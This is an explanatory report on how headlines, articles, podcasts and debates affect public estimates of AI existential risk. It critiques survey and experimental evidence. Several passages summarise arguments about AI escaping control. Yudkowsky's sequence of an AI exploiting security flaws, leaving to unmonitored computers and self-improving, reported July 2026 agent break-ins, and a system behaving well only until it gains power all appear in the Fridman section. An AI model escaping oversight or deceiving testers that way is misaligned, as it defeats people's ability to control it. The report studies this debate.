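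Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in quality or sensationalism.

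Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause something or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. Study 1 measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that answers to the capability question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

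The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on the scale. A positive number means people who read these headlines gave higher ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
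| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
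| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at this threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline affected anybody. The adjusted p-values account for this, so they are the ones to use.

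The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.25, as it would if one reader in four moved up a whole point and the rest didn't move. That is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. The result was weaker on the ten-point scale, where it failed the adjusted test and the rise of 0.31 covered only 3% of the distance from 1 to 10. The change is probably real, since it appeared in two separate studies, but its size depends on how the question is asked.

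Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In Study 1 it rose, which would fit the idea that a frightening story makes AI seem more dangerous in general, though Study 3 gave only weak support for that. One result in Study 2 suggests distraction, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the significance threshold. Bias or job loss may have seemed less serious to them by comparison. However, they also rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely.

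Study 3 repeated the question about impact with more participants and found a small difference in the other direction. Its p-value implies that the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A little distraction is therefore still possible, and Hoes and Gilardi's title is slightly stronger than their conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of it. The strong version of the hypothesis, in which reading about extinction makes people forget everyday harms, is poorly supported. In Study 3 every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

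Participants rated the impact of existential risks about equal to that of immediate harms and of benefits. This is hard to take literally, since hardly anyone can believe that extinction would matter no more than biased software. As in the German survey, where the public rated the destruction of humanity surprisingly mildly, people may have answered quickly or given anything serious a high number.

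The experiments also can't show whether stories about extinction displace other coverage, because the control group read nothing. If an editor drops a story about a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition to run one about Hinton, readers could end up less concerned about facial recognition than they would have been. Extinction risk could also displace other issues among officials and researchers, who have limited time and money. Critics who make this argument need evidence about newspapers, budgets and parliamentary agendas, which a survey of readers' worries can't provide.

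### Longer articles and videos

Whole articles and videos give people more exposure than five short headlines. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, tested them in ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

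Participants also listed events that could cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% across surveys placed AI higher on the list or added it for the first time, with individual surveys ranging from 26% to 64%. Videos raised the extinction estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

This is a pre-post survey without a control group, so it can't show how much of the rise the content caused. Participants knew what the item was about and answered the same question twice, so some may have raised their estimate because they thought the researchers wanted them to (a demand effect). Others may have thought harder the second time, whatever they had read. A control group that watched a video about something else and then answered again would show how large these influences are. If its estimates had risen by four points, for example, the warnings would account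 for less than half of the 6.8-point rise.

The researchers' scoring rule makes the problem worse for the list of events. They counted a higher place for AI as a success, and an unchanged or lower place as no effect. People who hesitate between two answers will sometimes change them for no reason, and under this rule every random move upwards counts as greater awareness, while moves downwards don't cancel it. The average probability doesn't have this flaw, but a few people can move it a long way. A rise of 6.8 points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten went up by 68 points.

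The comparison between articles and videos is more reliable, because all participants answered twice and any effect of repetition should be similar across the surveys. But it doesn't isolate the effect of format. One reader of the results suggested that an item's length might matter, and another that a CNN clip with Stephen Hawking did well because of his reputation. A third pointed out that the participants, who also came from Prolific, were more liberal and better educated than the general population.

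A more recent experiment has a similar weakness but measured more than one kind of opinion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they also gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. They kept the 97 people who passed a reading test.

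Afterwards, these readers took a clearly darker view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this shift, which means the data fit a change that many times better than no change. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. This second result is less secure than it looks, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and the later wording may have led to gloomier answers.

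The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' beliefs about humans losing control of AI. It is strange that articles about catastrophe changed readers' overall opinion of AI but not clearly the belief they most directly addressed. The affect heuristic is one possible explanation, since a general feeling about AI may change faster than a specific belief. But the questions about control also differed before and after reading, and a study of fewer than a hundred readers could easily have missed a moderate change.

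Reading the packet did not change how much people expected AI to replace human workers. The evidence favoured no change over a change by about seven to one. This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found, since reading several pages about catastrophe did not make people think that jobs such as their doctor's or teacher's were any safer.

### A message that people believe but don't act on

Campaigners care more about whether people will sign a petition or write to a politician than about what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings best prompt such action. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling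 of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups and reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, which helps when they would otherwise call everything important. It also shows how much stronger one message is than another, but not how strong any of them is in absolute terms. Someone who would march over all six themes could give the same answers as someone who would do nothing about any of them. Some theme has to come last, so last place doesn't mean that a message puts people off. The survey also didn't check whether anybody signed or wrote anything.

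Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as the best about as often as the worst. Better wording might have raised the score for existential risk too, but that theme scored poorly in so many groups that wording is unlikely to be the only reason.

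Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against messages that contain them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. All three ideas have research behind them, but this survey didn't test any of them because it measured only which messages people preferred.

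Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three explanations. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them did better than those about existential risk. In focus groups, people who talked about children's safety repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. If reminders of death made people reject a message, the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should also have failed, but they made people rate the danger higher. Personal relevance fits the ranking better, since a parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot and most workers can imagine losing a job.

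But relevance may not be enough to produce action. The same focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. Many participants thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This complicates a strategy built on jobs, and Trippenbach and colleagues don't resolve the problem.

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public for stronger AI rules, and the paper openly argues for a campaign as much as it reports a study. The authors take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish for it to rank last. But the foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey earlier that year, and the new result supported its plan. Another team should repeat the test with messages written by people outside the campaign.

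Trippenbach and colleagues want to use worry about everyday harms to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. Their plan reverses the distraction hypothesis, in which critics feared that talk of extinction would take attention from everyday harms. Whether the plan works depends on the rules, since a law that protects teenagers from chatbots does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

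### What a single reading can't show

All these experiments measured people's answers while they were looking at the message or within minutes of reading it, so they don't show how many participants still thought differently a week later. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't test this but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. That research used other messages, and opinions about an unfamiliar risk could fade faster, or last longer because people have few earlier opinions to return to.

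When people read similar stories repeatedly, the total effect depends heavily on how long each story's effect lasts. Suppose one story about extinction raises a reader's rating by 0.25 points, and half of any rise disappears within a week. A person who reads one story every week will eventually be about 0.5 points higher after each reading, because 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on approaches 0.5. If nine-tenths of the rise disappears each week, the total levels off at about 0.28. An experiment with one reading can measure the 0.25 but not the rate of fading, so its result is compatible with the news having a large effect or almost none. Hou and colleagues express the same reservation about their main result, since wording that has no visible effect in one session might have one over years.

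In the national polls, concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. That pattern is consistent with this kind of build-up, but also with later warnings and reassurances cancelling each other out.

Readers outside an experiment also get competing messages. Participants in the studies by Hoes and Gilardi saw five headlines that all pointed the same way, whereas a newspaper might print Hinton's warning, LeCun's dismissal and a story about an AI doctor in the same week. A warning may have less effect once someone has answered it, but only a few researchers have tested warnings together with counterarguments.

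Everybody in these studies had to look at the material, and most were paid for it, but at home people can scroll past. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the late summer of 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. This is weak evidence about people's beliefs, since they can worry about something without searching for it, but it suggests that many people who saw a headline about extinction never looked for the argument behind it.

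## Podcasts as a source of views on AI risk

Podcasts often let people hear the argument behind a headline from the person who made that argument. Lex Fridman, an American computer scientist who has interviewed many of the best-known people in AI, usually talks to a guest for two or three hours. That is long enough for a host to ask why a scientist expects catastrophe, how sure they are and what would change their mind.

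Long interviews also have weaknesses. Most hosts talk to one guest at a time, so listeners rarely hear another specialist object. Listeners also choose their shows, and many come to trust a host they have followed for years. Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* describes a "one-sided sense of closeness" that some people feel with hosts, which video can deepen by adding facial expressions and body language. An episode's title almost certainly reaches far more people than its third hour, because people who scroll past the episode can still read the title.

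### How many people listen, and whether they trust what they hear

According to Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, 54% of American adults in August 2025 had listened to a podcast in the past year, and 32% got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. Just 10% did so often, and 6% preferred podcasts to every other source of news. Among adults under 50, 39% got news this way, compared with 24% of older adults.

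The share of people who got news from podcasts rose most between 2022 and 2023, from 23% to 30%, while concern about AI rose by 14 points. Even if every new listener had become concerned because of podcasts, that would explain only half of the increase. Long-standing listeners could have changed their minds too, but most of them also got news from other sources. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, about 15% of Americans, 11% of Norwegians and 7% of Britons listened to a news podcast each week, and fewer than 2% of people called podcasts their main source of news. These figures may understate the audience for talk about AI risk, since some people wouldn't call a long conversation with a scientist "news".

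Most people who hear news on podcasts trust it, but generally no more than they trust news from other sources. Axios' *Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (2023) reports that 87% of those who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate, though people might say the same of a newspaper. When Pew Research Center asked for a comparison in 2025, 53% of podcast news consumers trusted podcasts about as much as their other sources, while 23% trusted them more and 23% less. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to trust podcasts more (31% against 15%).

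Trust also varies with the type of show. *Trust in Pod* (Johnson and McCall, 2025) surveyed 1,102 people, recruited mostly through podcast fan groups on Facebook and Reddit. About 65% of those who listened to news podcasts trusted the news there, but only 40% of respondents trusted news on other shows, such as comedy or true crime. The sample was far from representative, since more than nine in ten listened to true crime. A show like Fridman's also fits neither category well. All these surveys asked about news rather than forecasts, and a listener who trusts a host to present Hinton's views fairly can still doubt that Hinton is right.

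### How Lex Fridman's guests disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used three language models to identify where Lex Fridman's optimistic and pessimistic guests disagree. It covered 463 of the 465 episodes he released from 2018 to 20 April 2025, as the other two were unavailable.

GPT-4.1 first divided each transcript by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately summarised what the guest said about AI, and GPT-4.1 compared the two summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The models then turned the summaries into chains of reasoning. Each chain has a conclusion and premises, which can be facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions or values. For example, "crime has risen by 5%" is a factual premise, "more police patrols would reduce crime" is a causal one and "safety matters more than privacy" is a value. The models also added premises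 that the guest left unsaid but needed to reach the conclusion. About 96% of the chains contained at least one of these.

The result was 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of the 82 on existential risk, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. The models then searched each of those 1,072 pairs for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict between the two chains that doesn't depend on another one.

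The three models agreed with each other at least 75% of the time on every task. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models may share the same mistakes. But human checkers also accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation for the paper's September 2026 revision, which extends to episode 493.

The revision also changed some of the findings. The table shows where disagreements began. The two right-hand columns come from the revision, which added a third debate, about AI and human relationships.

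| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk (2025) | Existential risk (2026) | Jobs (2026) | Relationships (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | 37% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 27% | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Facts | 19% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Definitions | 17% | 4% | under 1% | 10% |
| Values | 1% | 11% | 7% | 30% |

In both versions, guests who disagreed about existential risk disagreed most often about causes, and more often than the number of causal claims they made would predict. In the 2025 version, causal claims made up 28% of the premises in the average pair but 37% of the roots of disagreement. Factual claims made up 38% of the premises but 19% of the roots, so optimists and pessimists seem to accept many of the same facts and draw different lessons from them.

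Truong and colleagues conclude that the causal disputes about existential risk are essentially about whether AI's behaviour is designed or emergent. Optimists think engineers design AI and can therefore correct it, while pessimists think dangerous abilities and behaviour emerge from a process that nobody fully controls. The disputes about jobs, they say, concern whether AI will destroy many jobs and create many others, as earlier technologies did. In the 2025 version, about 70% of the causal disputes about jobs were over whether history is a reliable guide.

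The contrast between design and emergence is the researchers' interpretation. The models sorted the causal disputes about existential risk into 63 questions, then Truong and colleagues grouped these by hand into 12 themes and saw the contrast in every theme. Another team might have organised the questions differently, but the interpretation fits what the guests have written elsewhere, especially the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that companies grow AI systems rather than design them.

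The finding that values hardly matter is less secure. In the revision, values were the root of 11% of the disagreements about existential risk, up from 1%, perhaps partly because the revised method allowed a pair to have more than one root. Another problem is that guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated. The models had to fill these in and tended to choose ones nobody would dispute, such as "humanity being destroyed is bad". Two people can agree on that and still disagree about how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer. The method will probably miss that disagreement if neither person states it.

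Guests' values are easier to see when they talk about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. In a different episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he preferred real human interaction. Measuring users' moods would not settle their disagreement.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy, step by step

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy appeared on the show separately, in episodes 416 and 431. According to the chain that the models extracted, LeCun argued that human-level AI will arrive gradually because it needs advances in several abilities, including memory, reasoning and planning, and that gradual progress gives people time to develop safety measures. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can control a system's behaviour through its design. AI should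 become safe the way jet engines did, through decades of small improvements. He said that predictions of doom assume a sudden arrival, and the models added a second assumption to the chain, a drive to dominate. He thought both assumptions were false, so he concluded that the predictions were implausible.

Yampolskiy concluded that the risks of superintelligent AI are overwhelming and that people cannot adequately control them. He thought it could destroy humanity, cause extreme suffering or leave people without a purpose. He argued that modern AI's dangers are unpredictable because developers don't design it directly, and it emerges from a training process they understand poorly. Today's systems already do things their makers didn't intend, and some have abilities that developers discover only after release. Developers can't test for dangers they haven't thought of, and no test can rule out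 that a system is behaving well only until it has power. An attacker needs to find just one weakness, and a single failure of superintelligence could be final. He thought that only a pause until developers could prove their systems safe would prevent catastrophe, but that a worldwide pause wasn't feasible.

The models traced the disagreement to LeCun's premise that design can control AI's behaviour and Yampolskiy's premise that controlling superintelligence is "fundamentally impossible". They labelled the disagreement factual, which in this method means that the speakers asserted their premises as true without giving a cause. The label does not imply that anyone could look up the answer, since nobody has ever tried to control a superintelligence.

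The chains also make it easier to see where each argument is weak. LeCun's conclusion holds only if catastrophe depends on AI arriving suddenly or having a drive to dominate. Hinton's argument about subgoals needs neither, because a system could seek control gradually and only as a means to something else. Yampolskiy infers that catastrophe is unavoidable because no test can guarantee safety, but no test can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either, and nearly all flights land safely. LeCun and Yampolskiy may also have had different systems in mind. Much of Yampolskiy's evidence comes from systems that companies train today, whereas LeCun expects engineers to build something different. They never appeared together, so neither had to answer the other's argument.

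Marc Andreessen (episode 386) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (episode 368) disagreed about whether the argument for existential risk can be tested. Andreessen called it unfounded speculation. Yudkowsky described a sequence in which an AI system finds security flaws, reaches the internet without permission, moves to unmonitored computers and improves itself until it can kill everyone. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show that AI agents can now carry out something like the first of these steps. That counts against Andreessen's claim that nothing in the argument is testable, but it is not evidence that the last step would follow.

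### What one show's guests can tell us

Truong and colleagues chose Fridman's podcast because its guests are influential and have time to explain themselves, but they acknowledge that the guests aren't a random sample. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. People from the arts and media were underrepresented. Their odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about two and a half times those of academics, so a show with more of them would probably have been more pessimistic about AI risk.

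The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each of the 26 optimistic conclusions about existential risk appears in 43 pairs, so one unusual argument can affect 43 results. The jobs debate in the 2025 version rested on seven optimistic and six pessimistic conclusions, so each pessimistic one appeared in a sixth of the pairs. This may be why the main source of disagreement about jobs changed from causes (59%) to forecasts (48%) when the researchers revised their method and compared far more conclusions. The revision also uses a statistical test that accounts for the overlap between pairs.

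Some of the paired guests spoke years apart. The investor Ray Dalio appeared in episode 54 of Fridman's podcast, and Sam Altman appeared in episode 367, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Dalio was talking about automation in general, and nobody knows how he would have responded to Altman's argument about AI. Across all topics, the odds of a pessimistic conclusion were almost 50% higher after ChatGPT's release. Guests may have become more worried, or Fridman may have invited more people who already were.

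The study is therefore good evidence of which arguments a large audience could hear and how those arguments fit together. It can't show how common each view is among experts, or what listeners took away, because nobody asked them. Regular listeners heard a good deal about extinction, although existential risk accounts for about one in fifteen of the topic labels in the revised version. It came up more often than jobs (209 labels against 120) or misinformation (114).

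### What the titles said and what the guests said

The Diary of a CEO, a British interview show hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, released a long conversation with Hinton in June 2025. Its YouTube title attributed to him the words "We've Already Lost Control!" The title presented loss of control as a fact, but in the interview Hinton described it as a danger that people might still avoid by finding a way to build AI that wouldn't want to take over. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20% and called this a gut feeling.

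Fridman's titles are usually calmer. He called his 2023 interview with Altman "OpenAI CEO on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI", which doesn't indicate what Altman thought that future would be. Altman said that AI would make many jobs go away, improve others and create new ones that are hard to imagine, and that society would become much richer. A clip of only his remark about jobs going away would sound like a warning. Dalio, whom the study classed as a pessimist, also expected automation to displace workers and to be beneficial on average. A short clip of either man would not make clear that they differed over whether the gains would be widely shared, and over whether a change that helps the average person but harms many others calls for emergency action.

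Some titles don't exaggerate. Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky was titled "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization", which fairly summarizes what Yudkowsky believes. A few episodes can't establish how often titles mislead, but they show that the title is a poor guide to the guest's opinion. This matters because the title may affect people who never listen to the episode. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading five headlines with short introductions made participants see AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe.

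Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* is a 2024 episode of Entanglements, a podcast that brings together experts who disagree. The guests were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan answered no to the title's question. Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone and a 70% chance of some sort of catastrophe, which might not kill everyone.

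The full conversation included the distinction between the two estimates, but the speakers lost track of it and focused on the larger one. Host Brooke Borel introduced Kokotajlo's 70% as his p(doom), and her co-host Anna Rothschild said it was far higher than she had expected. Narayanan later admitted that he had been "a little jittery" about it, and Kokotajlo himself referred to a 70% chance of doom. Listeners who remember only one figure from the episode will probably remember the 70%, although Kokotajlo's estimate for extinction was less than a third as high.

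Interviewing Kokotajlo and Narayanan together produced exchanges that separate interviews couldn't. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all economically valuable work) by the end of 2027. Narayanan put the chance by 2030 at no more than 1% and thought one in a million more believable. Both still wanted laws requiring companies to tell the public and the government what their systems can do. Narayanan also argued that if people have to rely on an AI's good intentions to keep them safe, they have already lost. Kokotajlo liked the point and wondered whether his time at OpenAI had lowered his standards.

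Podcast episodes stay online after their claims about AI go out of date. Narayanan said on a podcast that AI was still very bad at automating AI research, which was a reasonable description in 2024. Amodei has since reported that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but someone who plays the episode now could easily think Narayanan's description is current.

### Whether listening changes minds

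Podcasts might persuade people more than text does, because listeners hear a human voice and can't easily skip to the other side of the argument. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested podcasts together with search results. Their 483 participants gave their opinion on a statement, such as "obesity is a disease", on a seven-point scale. They then listened to a podcast and looked at search results, in one order or the other, and gave their opinion again after each.

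Most participants changed their answers, and those who heard the podcast first changed them more. Opinions also changed more on moderately controversial subjects, such as the safety of mobile phone radiation, than on highly controversial ones such as abortion. None of the six statements was about AI, but existential risk from AI seems likely to resemble phone radiation more than abortion, because few people had firm views on it before 2023. If so, a podcast could have a fairly large effect on what people think of it.

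However, Wang and colleagues gave every participant both a podcast and search results, so their experiment tests the effect of the order and can't show how much the podcast alone changed opinions. Earlier work they cite compared the two formats directly and found no significant difference. AI software also generated the podcasts, so participants had no familiar host to trust. If podcasts are persuasive because listeners trust the host, this experiment would have missed most of the effect.

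The two hosts of Entanglements described how their views had changed. Rothschild had assumed that the warnings were overblown and ended up slightly more scared, though she felt better informed. Borel, who had been more worried to begin with, felt a little better. Two journalists don't represent an audience, but their reactions show why changes in an audience's views can be hard to measure. If half the listeners became more worried and half became less worried by the same amount, a survey that reported only the average would show no effect.

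## What hearing experts argue does to a listener's estimate

Organisers and researchers have measured how arguments about AI risk affect listeners by asking large groups for their views before and after they heard the case. They have done this with a stage debate, short written arguments, a book talk and months of discussion among forecasters. Some of these audiences became more worried and others less, while the forecasters, who argued longest, hardly changed their views.

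### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, a sold-out audience in Toronto heard four scientists debate whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued in favour. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against.

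Bengio and Tegmark argued that superhuman AI might be only 5 to 20 years away and that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, voted the same way for mostly different reasons. LeCun thought human-level AI would come and engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought it was a long way off, and that talk of extinction was a dangerous distraction from bias and misinformation.

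Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI was an existential threat and 33% disagreed. Accounts of the closing vote conflict. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of 3 points and names the "con" side as the winner. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts that side's gain at 4 points, and another account gives a closing vote of 61% to 39%, a change of 6 points. The organiser collected the votes, so its 3-point figure is the one to use, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. The 6-point figure might come from confusing swing with lead, because a 3-point swing cuts the lead by 6 points, here from 34 to 28.

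The organiser's news item, Munk Debates (2023), reports that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The vote can't show that, because a swing is a net figure. A 3-point swing could also mean that 15% of the audience moved one way and 12% the other.

Even a net loss of 3 points may have had little to do with the arguments. Scoring a debate by swing favours the side that starts behind, because the other side has more supporters to lose. If 9% of each camp had switched for no particular reason, 6% of the audience would have moved from yes to no and 3% from no to yes, which matches the official result.

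The voting system also reportedly broke down at the end, and the organisers asked for closing votes by email. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 people attended and none of them changed their mind. If half of the 670 yes voters and 57% of the 330 no voters answered the email, the tally would be 335 to 188, or 64% to 36%.

The question was also a crude measure, because the motion gave no probability or deadline. Someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 20% might have voted yes both times. A listener who thought AI would be deadly unless engineers prevented it, but trusted them to do so, could have voted either way. We can conclude little more than that Bengio and Tegmark didn't visibly win over more of an already receptive audience when opponents answered them immediately.

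### Short arguments, with and without a reply

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four quick polls that collected probabilities instead of votes from about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

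In some of the smaller polls, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled the researchers, who came to suspect that the counterarguments were the cause. After they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the arguments about danger increased the average by about 1.3 percentage points.

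A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such splits. It ignores people who didn't move and treats each of the others as a coin toss. The probability that 28 fair coins split at least as unevenly as 21 to 7, in either direction, is

2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + ... + C(28,7)] ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.013

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k coins out of 28. The fall among people who saw counterarguments is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. In the main poll, the percentages correspond to roughly 100 people who went up and 75 who went down. The same test gives a probability of 0.06 to 0.07, depending on the version used, so the rise could more easily be chance.

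The contrast between the two conditions is stronger evidence than either result alone. Among people who changed their estimates, three-quarters of those who saw counterarguments lowered them, compared with about 43% of those who didn't. A difference that large would occur by chance well under one time in a hundred. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two conditions, which came from different polls. One of the groups had only 40 people, and AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy".

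It is also unclear whether the quality of the counterarguments mattered, since people may simply mark a claim down when they see a list of objections under it. One reader of the results suggested printing a response under each counterargument. If estimates then returned to where they had started, the mere presence of an objection would be the more likely reason they had fallen. If they rose above that level, the original argument must have had some force.

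### What the music argument revealed

One of the eleven arguments was a kind of placebo. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It still ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising estimates, ahead of two arguments about real dangers.

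Some of the 1.3-point rise may therefore be random drift or a demand effect. Estimating the effect of the real arguments requires subtracting the change in the music group, which had only about 45 people.

The individual answers don't always make sense either. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The researchers noticed that people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, presumably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who answered by clicking a button for a range gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem reasonable.

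The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst of all. It told people that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, but participants had already given a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Another reader pointed out that 5% would pull such people down, so the argument may have done worst because participants trusted the experts and lowered their estimates towards 5%. A campaigner who quotes the 5% from the survey by Grace and colleagues may reassure as many people as they alarm.

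The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people making catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival agent came next. This agrees with the Quinnipiac poll, in which misuse by people worried more Americans than rogue agents did. It suggests that the loss-of-control argument, which matters most to Hinton and Bengio, isn't the easiest to convey in a paragraph.

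The form of a question can affect people's estimates far more than any argument. In a public survey for a forecasting tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, according to the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This is like going from 5% to one in 20 million. People seem to think of percentages as numbers from 1 to 99 and of odds as the chance of winning a lottery. The two versions may also have come with different examples, which could have affected the answers. Even if the examples account for most of the gap, a shift of 1.3 points is tiny by comparison. Many members of the public may not have a definite probability in mind for an argument to change.

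### An evening with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues. One was that language models may be well placed to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

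*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people completed matching anonymous surveys before and after a public event. They estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 keeping them the same. The table shows how the change varied with what people said they had already heard about the subject, excluding the one person who had heard nothing.

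| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

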